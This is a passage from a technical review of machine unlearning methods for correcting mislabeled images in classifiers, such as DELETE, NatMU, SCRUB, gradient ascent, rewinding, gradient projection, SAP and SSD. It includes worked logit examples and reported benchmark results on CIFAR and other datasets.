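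### From whole classes to scattered errors

DELETE is designed to remove every image of a class, and its goal is a model that misclassifies those images. If the class is "dog", real dogs are therefore supposed to lose their label. But when the problem is 500 cats mislabeled "dog", the model must still classify thousands of real dogs as dogs after unlearning.

The last-layer calculation from earlier shows the risk. Suppose the model takes one step of size 1 on each of five flagged cats, all with the probabilities above. A correctly labeled cat starts with logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog and 0.5 for truck, and has a feature overlap of 0.9 with each flagged cat. After the five steps, its logits are about 7.2, −2.1 and 1.3. The model still classifies it as a cat, whereas five steps with "truck" labels would have made the model classify it as a truck.

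The result is worse for a real dog, which the model now classifies as a cat. Its logits start at 2.0 for cat and 4.0 for dog and, with an overlap of 0.5, end at 3.8 for cat and 1.8 for dog. The masked target prevents the false link between cats and trucks but doesn't protect dogs that resemble the flagged cats. Correct replacement labels have the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is to train on the retain set as well. Combining the masked target with retain-set training still needs to be tested on mislabeled images, because DELETE's published results come from the forget set alone.

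### Leaning toward similar classes

Even for whole classes, the masked target does not quite match a retrained model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, examined the same rescaled probabilities and found that retrained models lean further toward classes similar to the missing one. Their method, TREW, tilts the target in that direction:

$$p^{\text{tilted}}_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_{j \neq u} p_j\, e^{\beta s_j}}$$

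Here $s_i$ is the similarity between class $i$ and the removed class, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. At $\beta = 0$, the result is DELETE's target.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared methods for making a CIFAR-10 model forget automobiles. For each method, they measured the share of automobile images that a small classifier labeled as trucks using only the model's truck logit. The share was 90% for retrained models, 84% for TREW and 35% for random relabeling.

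For scattered errors, the tilt can help or hurt. Suppose "cat" has a similarity of 0.9 to "dog", "truck" has 0.1, and $\beta$ is 2. The target for the cat mislabeled "dog" then moves from 80% cat to 95% cat. But if the photograph shows a truck mislabeled "dog", and its masked target is 70% truck and 30% cat, the same tilt changes the target to 32% truck and 68% cat. The most likely class was correct before the tilt and is wrong after it. This can happen because the tilt favors classes that resemble the given label, and a wrong label may be unrelated to what the picture shows.

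### Blending in a correctly labeled image

NatMU, from He and colleagues, changes the picture instead of softening the label. For one of the cats labeled "dog", it works as follows:

1. Rank the classes by the original model's probabilities, leave out "dog", and keep the top four. They might be cat, deer, horse and truck.
2. Choose one retain-set image from each of these classes.
3. Blend the flagged photograph with each of the four images, pixel by pixel.
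4. Label each blend with the label of its retain-set image. The blend of the flagged cat and a truck gets the label "truck".
5. Add the four blends to the retain set and fine-tune the original model on the mixture, usually for five passes.

If $x_f$ is the flagged photograph, $x_r$ the retain-set image and $m$ a mask with a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel, the blend is:

$$x_{\text{blend}} = m \circ x_f + (1 - m) \circ x_r$$

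The symbol $\circ$ multiplies each pixel by its own weight. In the first mask, the weight rises from 0 at the left and right edges to 1 in the middle, so the flagged cat fills the center and the other image shows at the sides. The second mask reverses this, and the last two are the same pair rotated 90 degrees. Developers can add a small constant to all the weights to give the flagged photograph a larger share.

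Training on a blend labeled "truck" strengthens the link between a real truck and its label, which the model already learned from the retain set. Any response to the flagged photograph that favors "dog" makes the prediction worse, so training weakens it. The model doesn't need to learn that a cat is a truck, because the truck half of the blend already supports that label.

The model could still learn the false link, since some of the blend's features come from the cat. He and colleagues checked this with correctly labeled CIFAR-100 images. They showed the model the masked part of a forgotten image without its partner and counted how often it gave the replacement label. The model rarely did so after training with the partner images, but it quickly learned the false label when the partners were left out of training.

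Removing the partners also caused over-forgetting. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten images when they made up 1% of the training set.

| Training images made from each forgotten image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (retrained model) | 92.8% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| Four blends with retain-set images | 93.1% | 75.1% | 68.7% |
| Four masked copies, no partner | 86.6% | 58.0% | 44.3% |
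| Four whole copies, new labels | 27.8% | 1.2% | 4.5% |

The method in the bottom row is a form of random relabeling that takes its labels from the model's most likely other classes. Showing only part of each image reduced the damage, and adding a correctly labeled partner removed nearly all of it.

The blends make the training set larger. The 500 flagged cats would add only 2,000 images to the other 49,500, which hardly matters. But if 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, NatMU would add 40,000 blends to a retain set of 40,000, and each pass would take about 60% longer than a pass through the original data.

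### Longer runs and borrowed settings

NatMU's most striking result comes from CIFAR-20, the version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes. In this test, He and colleagues had a model forget one narrower group, "Vehicle2", while the rest of its broad class stayed in the training data. The next table shows accuracy after 20 passes.

| Model | Forgotten training images | New images of the same kind | Other test images |
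| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 45.7% | 46.2% | 85.0% |
| Random relabeling | 0.0% | 17.2% | 84.6% |
| SalUn | 0.1% | 17.6% | 84.7% |
| Bad Teacher | 6.3% | 35.6% | 85.7% |
| NatMU | 44.0% | 50.4% | 85.1% |

On the forgotten training images, NatMU was 1.72 points away from the retrained model, compared with 39.44 points for Bad Teacher and 45.72 points for random relabeling.

These figures come from runs that were too long for the older methods, and the gap of more than 40 points appears only in such runs. Overlong training is hard to avoid without a retrained model for comparison. After five passes, with settings tuned to match the retrained model, random relabeling was only 2.88 points away from it on the forgotten training images but still 11.8 points too low on new images of the same kind, so tuning had hidden part of the damage.

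Developers might instead tune a method on one task and reuse the settings on another. He and colleagues tuned each method for forgetting 10% of the training images, then used the same settings to forget 1%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forgotten images was 75.3% with retraining, 73.8% with NatMU, 39.7% with Bad Teacher, 38.0% with SalUn and 29.0% with random relabeling.

NatMU can still forget too much when it trains for a long time. When it was used to forget 10% of CIFAR-100 and ran for 20 passes, accuracy on the forgotten images fell to 68.4%, compared with 74.8% for the retrained model. It also needs the whole retain set, so developers who no longer have their data can't use it.

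### When the second choice is also wrong

Nobody appears to have tried DELETE or NatMU on ordinary labeling errors. Santana and Cordeiro's August 2026 comparison included neither. Their effect on mislabeled cats has to be inferred from how the methods are designed and from others' measurements of models that learned wrong labels.

DELETE relies heavily on the model's second choice. Suppose annotators labeled most long-muzzled cats "dog", so the model saw few of them under the right label. For one of these photographs, it might give 0.90 for dog, 0.07 for deer, 0.02 for cat and 0.01 for truck. The masked target is then 70% deer, 20% cat and 10% truck. If 30 such cats get similar targets, together they may teach the model to call long-muzzled cats deer. Boundary Shrink carries the same risk because it also depends on the nearest other class.

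A second batch of errors could have the same effect. If one annotator labeled these cats "dog" and another labeled similar ones "deer", removing "dog" from the target gives more weight to "deer", the other annotator's mistake.

Long training makes a wrong second choice more likely. In the networks that Li and colleagues tested, the nearest other class in the features was rarely the true one. The class with the second-highest probability isn't always the nearest in the features, but the last layer computes the probabilities from the features, so the result is a serious concern for DELETE. If a model gives 99.99% to "dog", the other nine classes share 0.01%, and rescaling in the masked target hides the problem by making tiny differences among them look like a clear preference.

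Soft targets can also be confidently wrong. In Fan and Li's test on CIFAR-100 with human labels, 19.2% of the model's proposals were wrong with high confidence, even on the images whose given labels seemed most reliable. Most of those wrong proposals repeated the given label. DELETE's mask would prevent that, but it can't make the remaining probabilities more accurate.

Developers who saved a copy of the model from early in training, before it had memorized the errors, could compute the masked targets from that copy. They can also inspect the targets before fine-tuning. If 400 of the 500 targets favor "cat" and 60 favor "deer", a person could check those 60 photographs in about five minutes.

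A wrong second choice should do less harm with NatMU. If "deer" ranks first after "dog", one of the four blends contains a real deer and has the label "deer", which is correct for half the picture. "Cat" is also included if it ranks anywhere in the top four after "dog". If it doesn't, the blends still weaken the link to "dog", and the correctly labeled cats in the retain set can lead the model to answer "cat".

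The quality of that answer depends on the retain set. NatMU aims to imitate the retrained model, which can still misclassify images like the removed ones, as happened with the crossed sevens. If nearly all the long-muzzled cats were labeled "dog", the retain set would contain few of them for the model to learn from, and the blends would not replace them. DELETE can pass on a mistake in the original model's ranking, whereas NatMU is more likely to leave the model without a reliable answer for the photograph.

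### A teacher that never saw the flagged images

Local Teacher Distillation, a May 2026 method by Dolgova and Stich, takes its targets from a new, small network instead of the original model. The ideal target would be the retrained model's prediction, which the method approximates. Dolgova and Stich pick the retain-set images whose features are closest to the forget set's average, train a small "teacher" on them with their given labels, and use it to classify the flagged images. The original model then trains on the retain set and the flagged images. The target for each flagged image is the teacher's three highest probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.

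They tested this on the task described earlier, removing half of the correctly labeled couches from CIFAR-100.

| Model | Removed couches | Retained couches | New couches | All test images | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 72.1% | 26 min |
| Random relabeling | 73.2% | 88.2% | 50.2% | 67.9% | 2.6 min |
| Local teacher | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 70.8% | 3.8 min |

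The local teacher came closer to retraining than random relabeling did on every accuracy measure except accuracy on new couches. There it was 6.6 points below retraining, about as much as those results varied between runs.

The results depended heavily on which images were chosen as neighbors. A teacher trained on the nearest images classified 48% of the removed couches correctly, about the same as the retrained model. A teacher trained on randomly chosen images classified only 0.3% correctly, and the model that learned from it recognized only 20%.

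This could be a serious weakness with mislabeled cats. The method finds neighbors using the features just before the original model's output. In the networks that Li and colleagues trained until they fitted the wrong labels, at least 93% of the mislabeled images were closer in those features to their wrong class than to any other. The nearest neighbors of the 500 cats would then be mostly dogs, and a teacher trained on dogs would predict "dog". Finding the neighbors with a network that never learned from these labels should avoid this. Dolgova and Stich also suggest separate neighborhoods or several teachers when the forget set is varied, which would suit one with both cats labeled "dog" and trucks labeled "automobile".

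## Methods that need no replacement label

Developers can also weaken a model's memory of a wrong label without training it toward another label. They therefore never train the model to replace a cat photograph's wrong label with "truck", which rules out the most direct way of creating a new error. But they still need something to move the model's answer to "cat", and the methods differ in what they use to do this.

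| Method | What it uses | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Retain set, or a clean sample of it | Continues ordinary training without the flagged images |
| Gradient ascent | Forget set | Raises the loss on the given labels |
| SCRUB | Both sets | Moves away from the original model on the forget set and stays close elsewhere |
| Rewinding | Forget set, plus a network trained on other models' weight histories | Estimates the weights from before the model learned the flagged images |
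| Gradient projection | Forget set, plus a stored summary of the training data | Changes the weights only in directions that retained images hardly use |
| SAP | 1,000 training images with low loss | Shrinks the directions that those images hardly use |

### Fine-tuning on the retain set

Fine-tuning on the retain set continues ordinary training without the flagged photographs. The model's predictions for those photographs change only because it uses the same weights for every image. Each step on a correctly labeled cat also raises the cat score of the flagged cats that resemble it, and no step reinforces the "dog" label for them anymore.

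The weakness of fine-tuning on the retain set is that a trained model already fits that data, so the gradients are small. In the five-class test by Kurmanji and colleagues, the original ResNet made no mistakes on the retained images of the two confused classes. Fine-tuning reduced the number of new images confused between the two classes only from 92 to 79, whereas retraining reduced it to 18. Fine-tuning only the later layers left 85 confused. Fine-tuning worked much better in the comparison by Santana and Cordeiro, perhaps because they had far more clean images and used a learning rate not much lower than in the original training.

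Fine-tuning also works poorly when the clean images don't contradict the error. Mozafari and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CLIP models on clean images, and the hidden mark still triggered the attacker's label every time. Clean images never contain the mark, so nothing in them contradicted its link to that label. In the DELETE experiments, however, fine-tuning did remove most of a backdoor. The problem should be milder for mislabeled cats, because most of them have correctly labeled counterparts in the retain set.

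The choice of clean images matters too. Kodge and colleagues tried fine-tuning on the training images with the lowest loss, which are the most likely to have correct labels, and accuracy on new images collapsed. They don't explain why, but such images are probably the easiest in the dataset and represent the rest poorly.

### Gradient ascent and why it runs away

Gradient ascent takes ordinary training steps on the flagged photographs with the sign reversed, so the loss on "dog" rises. If $q_j$ is the model's probability for class $j$, $u$ is the given label and $\eta$ is the step size, one step taken directly on the logits changes them by:

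$$\Delta o_u = -\eta\,(1 - q_u), \qquad \Delta o_j = \eta\,q_j \;\text{ for } j \neq u$$

The table follows the mislabeled cat that starts at 90% dog, 8% cat and 2% truck, with steps of size 1.

| Steps taken | Dog | Cat | Truck | Change in the dog logit at the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.10 |
| 4 | 79% | 18% | 3% | −0.21 |
| 7 | 43% | 52% | 5% | −0.57 |
| 10 | 1% | 98% | 1% | −0.99 |

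Gradient ascent takes larger steps as it succeeds, unlike ordinary training, whose steps shrink. At first it hardly affects a label the model has confidently memorized. Once the model's answer has changed and no more unlearning is needed, the steps are ten times larger than at the start, and they stay that large because the loss has no maximum.

The late steps cause most of the damage to predictions on other images. The real dog from earlier has logits of 2.0 for cat and 4.0 for dog, and a feature overlap of 0.5 with five flagged cats. One early step on each of the five cats lowers the real dog's dog logit to about 3.8, and the model still classifies it correctly. One late step on each would lower the dog logit to 1.5 and raise the cat logit to 4.4, so the model would classify the dog as a cat.

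Ascent on the cross-entropy loss can also make a full network's weights and gradients grow without bound, as *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows for language models. Adding ordinary training on retained data did not prevent excessive growth. In an example from *UNO* (2025), an image generator forgot the handwritten digit 1 after 49 updates, but it also forgot all the other digits.

The obvious remedy is to make the ascent step smaller. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set and sets the ascent step to a fraction of the descent step. But a step small enough to be safe may have no effect. Santana and Cordeiro used a learning rate 130 times lower for ascent than for the other methods, and ascent barely changed their models.

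*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) reports the same dilemma after comparing unlearned CIFAR-10 models with retrained ones. Across many settings, ascent usually either left the model almost unchanged or broke it, with or without descent on the retain set. Some runs forgot ten random images without breaking the model. To get such a result in practice, developers would need to know the right learning rate and stopping point in advance, and different images seem to need different stopping points.

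### Whether ascent at least goes the right way

Part of the case against ascent applies only to correctly labeled data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues proved that if the forget set $F$ is a random sample, a retrained model should be about as accurate on it as on new images:

$$P\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{Acc}_F| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2\,e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

For 500 images, the chance of a gap of 10 points or more is below 1 in 10,000. A method that drives accuracy on such a set toward zero therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. For cat images mislabeled "dog", the retrained model's accuracy against that label is close to zero, so raising the loss on it brings the model closer to the retrained one.

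A version of their logistic regression with a single weight $w$ shows the difference. Suppose a higher $w$ links cat features more strongly to the label "cat". Each cat labeled "cat" contributes a loss of $e^{-w}$, and a penalty of $0.05w^2$ keeps $w$ from growing too large.

If the forget set contains correctly labeled cats, the original and retrained models both end at $w = 1.75$. Descent on the retain set and equally strong ascent on the forget set then cancel, and the penalty pulls $w$ to 0. The model loses the link between cats and the label "cat", so it would have been better to leave the original model unchanged.

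Now suppose the forget set contains cats labeled "dog", which contribute $e^{w}$ instead, and that they make up a tenth of the cats. The original model ends at $w = 0.94$ and the retrained model again at $w = 1.75$. Ascent now correctly raises $w$, but the combined objective, $e^{-w} - e^{w} + 0.05w^2$, has no minimum, so $w$ passes 1.75 and keeps growing.

*Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) describes the general problem using an objective that subtracts $\rho$ times the forget loss from the retain loss. At $\rho = 0$, this is the retraining objective. Any positive $\rho$ also pushes the forget loss up, which retraining doesn't do, so a high loss on the forget set doesn't show that the model behaves like a retrained one.

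### Two classes and ten classes

Moving away from "dog" leads to "cat" in the table above only because "cat" was already the second choice. The formula for ascent raises each of the other logits in proportion to its class's current probability. The gap between the logits for cat and deer therefore changes by:

$$\Delta(o_{\text{cat}} - o_{\text{deer}}) = \eta\,(q_{\text{cat}} - q_{\text{deer}})$$

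Whichever of the other classes is ahead gets further ahead, so if the model ranks "deer" just after "dog" for a long-muzzled cat, it will end up confidently classifying the cat as a deer. The loss depends only on the probability of "dog" and contains no information about which of the other nine classes is right.

With only two classes, cat and dog, any probability that "dog" loses goes to "cat". Gradient ascent on "dog" therefore moves the logits in the same direction as training on "cat", but by a different amount. When the model gives "dog" a probability of 90%, a training step toward "cat" moves each logit by 0.9, while a step of ascent on "dog" moves each by only 0.1.

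With more classes, the evidence for "cat" has to come from another source, such as the correctly labeled cats in the retain set or what the network learned about cats before it memorized the errors.

### SCRUB

SCRUB combines a push away from the old answers with training on the retain set. It starts with two copies of the original model and freezes one of them. For each image, $d(x)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the frozen copy's probabilities to those of the copy in training. Kurmanji and colleagues minimize:

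$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x \in D_r} d(x) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x \in D_f} d(x)$$

$N_r$ and $N_f$ are the sizes of the retain set and the forget set. The first term keeps the model's answers on retained images close to the original ones, the second is the ordinary loss on the retained images' labels, and the third rewards answers on the flagged images that differ from the original ones. $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the relative weights of the terms.

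When Kurmanji and colleagues optimized all three terms at once, the loss oscillated, so they alternate between one pass over the forget set, which increases the distance, and one pass over the retain set, which repairs the damage. After several rounds, they finish with extra passes over the retain set. They stop once the error has risen on the forget set but not on the retain set.

The third term doesn't use the label "dog", so the distance grows whenever the probabilities change, even if the model becomes more certain of "dog". At the start, the two copies are identical and the gradient of the distance is zero, so some other small change has to determine the direction. Training on correctly labeled cats probably does this, because it nudges the model's predictions for the flagged cats toward "cat".

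This worked in the five-class test. The next table shows how the 200 new images from the two confused classes were classified. The counts for other classes come from subtracting one published figure from another.

| Model | ResNet, confused with each other | ResNet, sent to another class | All-CNN, confused with each other | All-CNN, sent to another class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 92 | 20 | 81 | 17 |
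| Retrained | 18 | 30 | 11 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning | 79 | 25 | 67 | 20 |
| Ascent with retain-set training | 69 | 26 | 62 | 23 |
| SCRUB | 20 | 18 | 18 | 34 |

SCRUB removed most of the confusion on both networks. On ResNet, it sent fewer images to a third class than retraining did. On All-CNN, a simpler image network, it sent seven more than retraining, a difference that could be chance because the results average three runs. Neither network showed the large drift to other classes that Bad Teacher caused in the same test.

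The main drawback is the number of settings to tune. Kodge and colleagues tried 675 combinations for SCRUB, compared with 16 values for their own method. They warn that tuning ascent-based methods can take more computing than retraining.

### Rewinding to earlier weights

Networks often predict the true label of a mislabeled image before they memorize the wrong one, so weights from earlier in training may classify the image correctly. Developers who saved copies during training can go back to one. Rewinding is for developers who have no saved copies and want to undo only what the model learned from the flagged images.

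A simple version, the task vector method, trains the model further on the flagged images with their given labels. This makes the error worse on purpose. If $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ the result, the method then moves in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{FT}} - \theta)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how far to go. The formula assumes that the path back is a straight line, but weights usually follow a curve during training. Jang and colleagues replace the straight line with a prediction:

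1. Fine-tune the model on the forget set, with the given labels, for a few passes.
2. Record the value of every weight after each pass.
3. Give each weight's values, and the changes between them, to a small network that predicts what the weight was some passes before the fine-tuning started.
4. Replace all the weights with the predictions, and repeat from step 1.

The small network learned from recorded training runs with other architectures and datasets, so developers don't have to train it for each new model. The method also works without classes. Jang and colleagues used it to make an image generator forget the digit 4. At about the same image quality, the generator still produced many images that looked like a 4 after gradient ascent, but none of the samples shown after rewinding did.

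Rewinding did best in the label-noise test, but it had no advantage over gradient ascent when the task was to forget a correctly labeled half of CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 85.04% after rewinding and 85.01% after gradient ascent, and results varied by about a percentage point between runs.

Rewinding has no natural stopping point either, and Jang and colleagues note that accuracy can fall to zero without one. A fully memorized photograph also produces almost no gradient, so the weights may hardly move in step 1, leaving little to extrapolate from.

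Mozafari and colleagues apply the straight-line formula when the training data is no longer available. Their method, CUTS, uses a small set of new images with the same kind of error. To repair the cat classifier, developers would label new cat photographs "dog", fine-tune on them, and subtract a multiple of the change in the weights. CUTS sets the multiple without true labels, by checking how often an image gets the same prediction as the images with the most similar features.

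With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, CUTS raised CLIP's accuracy from 83.1% to 95.5%, within a point of fine-tuning on the same images with correct labels. The two methods were also nearly equal on a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, where CUTS reached 79.8%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size didn't help. CUTS saves little labeling work under asymmetric noise, since someone has to know that the new photographs show cats. It saves more under symmetric noise, where developers can attach random labels to any suitable images.

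Developers can use an even simpler method if they still have the pretrained weights the model started from. Mozafari and colleagues moved step by step along the line from CLIP's pretrained weights to its fine-tuned ones. Accuracy on the correctly labeled images rose first, and the model fitted the wrong labels only near the end. Developers can choose the point on this line with the best validation accuracy, without further training.

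### Gradient projection

Gradient projection removes the part of each weight update that would affect the retained images and keeps the rest. This is possible because a layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, so a change in the weights at right angles to an input leaves the layer's output for that input the same.

Suppose a layer has two input features, the retained images all have the features (1, 0), and a flagged cat image has (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary update for the cat changes the layer's outputs for the retained images 0.6 times as much as its output for the cat. Projection removes the first component of the update, so the outputs for the retained images stay the same, and the output for the cat changes 0.64 times as much as it would without projection.

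Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, do this for every layer of a network:

1. Before deleting the training data, store a summary of each layer's inputs, the matrix $RR^\top$, where each column of $R$ holds the inputs for one image or image patch.
2. When the forget set arrives, compute the same matrix for it and subtract it, which leaves the matrix for the retain set.
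3. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the inputs vary and ranks them by strength. Keep the strongest, up to 90% or 95% of the total, as the columns of a matrix $M$.
4. Train on the forget set with a loss that lowers the probability of the given label, and project every gradient $G$ before using it:

$$G_\perp = G - G\,M M^\top$$

The main part of the loss is $-\log(1 - q_u)$, where $q_u$ is the probability of the given label. It falls to zero as the probability of "dog" does, so it doesn't decrease without limit as the loss in gradient ascent does. Its first step on the logits is the same as DELETE's.

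For mislabeled data, Hoang and colleagues add a term meant to make the model confident in one class other than the given label. This strengthens whichever class leads, so it helps if that class is "cat" and makes matters worse if it is "deer". (The sign of this term in the printed formula contradicts the explanation in the text, and the paper gives the same positive setting for all experiments, so it is unclear which version they ran.)

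They tested the method on a small network by swapping labels within pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cat and dog. They compared it with the two update formulas from Warnecke and colleagues, which need the true labels. The table gives test accuracy.

| Wrong labels, of 50,000 | Before repair | First-order formula | Second-order formula | Gradient projection | Retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
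| 5,000 | 86.1% | 86.6% | 87.4% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| 10,000 | 79.3% | 83.8% | 84.1% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| 15,000 | 69.7% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 85.5% | 88.7% |
| 20,000 | 56.8% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 85.1% | 87.7% |
| 25,000 | 45.4% | 68.0% | 68.3% | 83.1% | 86.9% |

Gradient projection recovered half of the lost accuracy with 5,000 wrong labels and 91% of it with 25,000. These are strong results for a method that isn't given the true labels, but the design of the test probably helped. When all the errors are swaps within fixed pairs, the model's second choice after "dog" will usually be "cat", which makes the problem much like one with two classes. Symmetric noise would be a harder test, since the second choice would have less to do with the error.

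The method fails when the flagged images have no features that the retained images lack. If a mislabeled cat had the features (1, 0) in the example above, projection would remove the entire update. Hoang and colleagues ran into this problem because correcting mislabeled images depends on the same features as classifying the retained ones. They therefore relax the restriction in the last layer, which also weakens the protection for real dogs.

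### SAP

Gradient projection changes the weights along directions that retained images hardly use. SAP (scaled activation projection) simply shrinks those directions, in a single update, and doesn't need to know which images are mislabeled. Kodge and colleagues reason that a network has to produce unusual internal activity to treat mislabeled images as exceptions. Suppressing activity that clean images don't need should then weaken the exceptions. SAP works as follows:

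1. Compute the model's loss on the training images, using their given labels, and select the 1,000 images with the lowest loss. These are the trusted images. A low loss suggests that the label is correct, since models usually fit wrong labels less well.
2. Run the trusted images through the network and collect the inputs to each layer in a matrix $R$. For layers that scan the image with a small window, each window position counts as a separate input.
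3. Apply singular value decomposition, $R = U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are the directions of activity, and each singular value $\sigma_i$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ measures how strong direction $i$ is.
4. Compute each direction's share of the total activity, $s_i$, and turn it into a scaling factor $\lambda_i$:

$$s_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\alpha s_i}{(\alpha - 1)s_i + 1}$$

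5. Build the projection matrix $P = U \Lambda U^\top$, where $\Lambda$ has the scaling factors on its diagonal, and multiply the layer's weights by it once:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W P^\top$$

The last step builds a filter into the layer's weights, which has the same effect as filtering the layer's inputs each time the model runs. The only setting to tune is $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, a direction with 1% of the activity would keep only 1% of its strength, which would ruin the model. Kodge and colleagues found that $\alpha = 30{,}000$ worked well across their tests with artificial noise. At that value, a direction with 1% of the activity keeps 99.7% of its strength, one with 0.01% keeps 75%, and one with 0.0001% keeps 3%. Raising $\alpha$ further leaves more of the exceptions in place, while lowering it removes features the model needs.

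The table adds SCRUB and SAP to the earlier fine-tuning results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the only mislabeling was between cats and dogs and between trucks and automobiles, and 25% of the labels in those four classes were wrong.

| Model | Symmetric noise, 25% | Errors between similar classes, 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 79.47% | 86.42% |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean images | 85.16% | 88.23% |
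| SCRUB with 1,000 retained and 200 flagged images | 83.77% | 88.00% |
| SCRUB with 5,000 retained and 1,000 flagged images | 85.33% | 89.29% |
| SAP | 85.49% | 87.92% |
| Retrained | 92.45% | 93.14% |

Under symmetric noise, SAP closed 46% of the gap to the retrained model. It scored 0.33 points higher than fine-tuning, which is within the variation between runs, but it needed no images known to be correctly labeled, while fine-tuning needed 5,000. Selective synaptic dampening, which also makes a single update, left accuracy unchanged at 79.48%.

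SAP gained 6.02 points under symmetric noise but only 1.50 when the errors fell between similar classes. Part of the reason is that only about a tenth of all the labels were wrong in the second case, so there was less to repair. But SAP also recovered a smaller share of the gap, 22%, and both fine-tuning and SCRUB did slightly better. This may be because SAP keeps features that are strong in the trusted images, including the features of real dogs that a network can also use to classify a long-muzzled cat as a dog. To memorize a random picture of a ship as a "frog", a network probably needs activity that clean images rarely produce.

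On Clothing1M, which has real labeling errors, SAP raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 67.48% to 69.64% and of a vision transformer from 69.12% to 71.43%. On Mini-WebVision, a set of images from the web, accuracy rose less, from 63.81% to 64.73%. SAP also improved models that had already been trained with protection against label noise. The accuracy of the best of these on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.64% to 90.51%.

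Mozafari and colleagues got much weaker results. They gave SAP correctly labeled images that the model had not trained on, because their tests assumed that the training data was no longer available. On CLIP with 40% asymmetric noise, SAP lowered accuracy to 81.4%, although fine-tuning on the same images worked well. They suspect that SAP needs images on which the model's loss is low, not just correctly labeled ones.

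A model that has trained for a long time may have memorized the mislabeled cats. Their loss on "dog" would then be close to zero too, so selecting images by low loss could put some of them among the 1,000 trusted images. Developers who already have a list of flagged photographs can exclude them before selecting.

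## When some wrong labels are missed and some right ones are flagged

In most experiments on mislabeled data, the forget set holds every mislabeled image and nothing else. Developers rarely know exactly which images are mislabeled. If they find only 250 of the 500 mislabeled cats, the other 250 stay in the retain set, and any method that trains on the retain set keeps teaching the model to call them dogs. If they also flag some real dogs by mistake, the method unlearns correct labels.

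To study missed errors, Goel and colleagues varied the discovery rate (the share of all corrupted examples that reaches the forget set) from 10% to 100%. They assume that developers carefully check a random sample of the data, so the errors they find are typical of the ones they miss. Automatic checks miss some kinds of errors more often than others. The gradient method of Li and colleagues, for example, missed a larger share of the errors between similar classes. With such a check, the mislabeled cats it missed would mostly be the ones that look like dogs.

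### What retraining leaves in place

Goel and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 in two separate ways. In one, the Interclass Confusion test, they swapped the labels of 5,000 cat and dog images, half of the two classes. In the other, they planted a trigger by turning a few pixels white in the corner of 500 images and giving all of them the same label.

Retrained models got steadily better at telling cats from dogs as the discovery rate rose, but retraining did not reduce the trigger's effect until developers had found more than about 80% of the altered images.

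The remaining labels may explain this. Half the cats start out labeled "dog". If developers find half of these errors, 2,500 cats labeled "cat" remain alongside 1,250 labeled "dog", so 67% of the labels are right. If they find 80% of the errors, 83% of the remaining labels are right. But every image with white pixels in the corner has the attacker's label, even when only 100 of the 500 trigger images are left, so the data contains no counterexamples.

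In the running example, the 250 missed cats labeled "dog" are a milder problem because 4,500 correctly labeled cats outnumber them. The exception is when most of the missed cats are of one kind, such as long-muzzled cats.

The table shows the change in retain accuracy, averaged over the ten discovery rates, and the average running time. Retain accuracy is accuracy away from the corrupted data.

| Method | Cat–dog swaps | Planted trigger | Minutes |
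| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | +0.44 | +0.75 | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | +0.79 | +0.97 | 10.5 |
| SCRUB | −3.27 | +0.69 | 16.9 |
| Bad Teacher | +0.23 | +0.29 | 33.2 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | −1.63 | −8.94 | 1.8 |

Fine-tuning corrected the cat–dog confusion better than SCRUB, but SCRUB did better against the trigger. Bad Teacher did poorly in both tests because its random targets conflict with the goal of correction, and it took two thirds as long as retraining. Missed errors make this worse, because the model also learns to copy the original model's wrong answers for the cats whose wrong labels were missed.

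SCRUB did much better in a test with only two classes. Goel and colleagues planted a trigger in PCam, a dataset of tissue scans with and without cancer. SCRUB worked well even when developers had found few of the altered scans, because moving the model away from one label could only move it toward the other.

### Selective synaptic dampening

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) involves no further training. It measures how important each weight is to a set of images by the average squared gradient of the loss, once on the forget set and once on the retain set. If $r_i$ is the forget-set importance of weight $\theta_i$ divided by its retain-set importance, the weight changes as follows:

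$$\theta_i \;\to\; \frac{\theta_i}{c\,r_i} \;\text{ if } r_i > t, \text{ otherwise } \theta_i \text{ stays the same}$$

The threshold $t$ determines which weights shrink, and $c$ determines by how much. With $c = 0.1$, a weight that matters 800 times as much to the forget set is divided by 80.

SSD removed the effect of the trigger when developers had found just 10% of the altered images, presumably because the same weights link the white pixels to the attacker's label in all of them. But SSD never improved on the original model against cat–dog confusion, even when the forget set contained every image with a swapped label.

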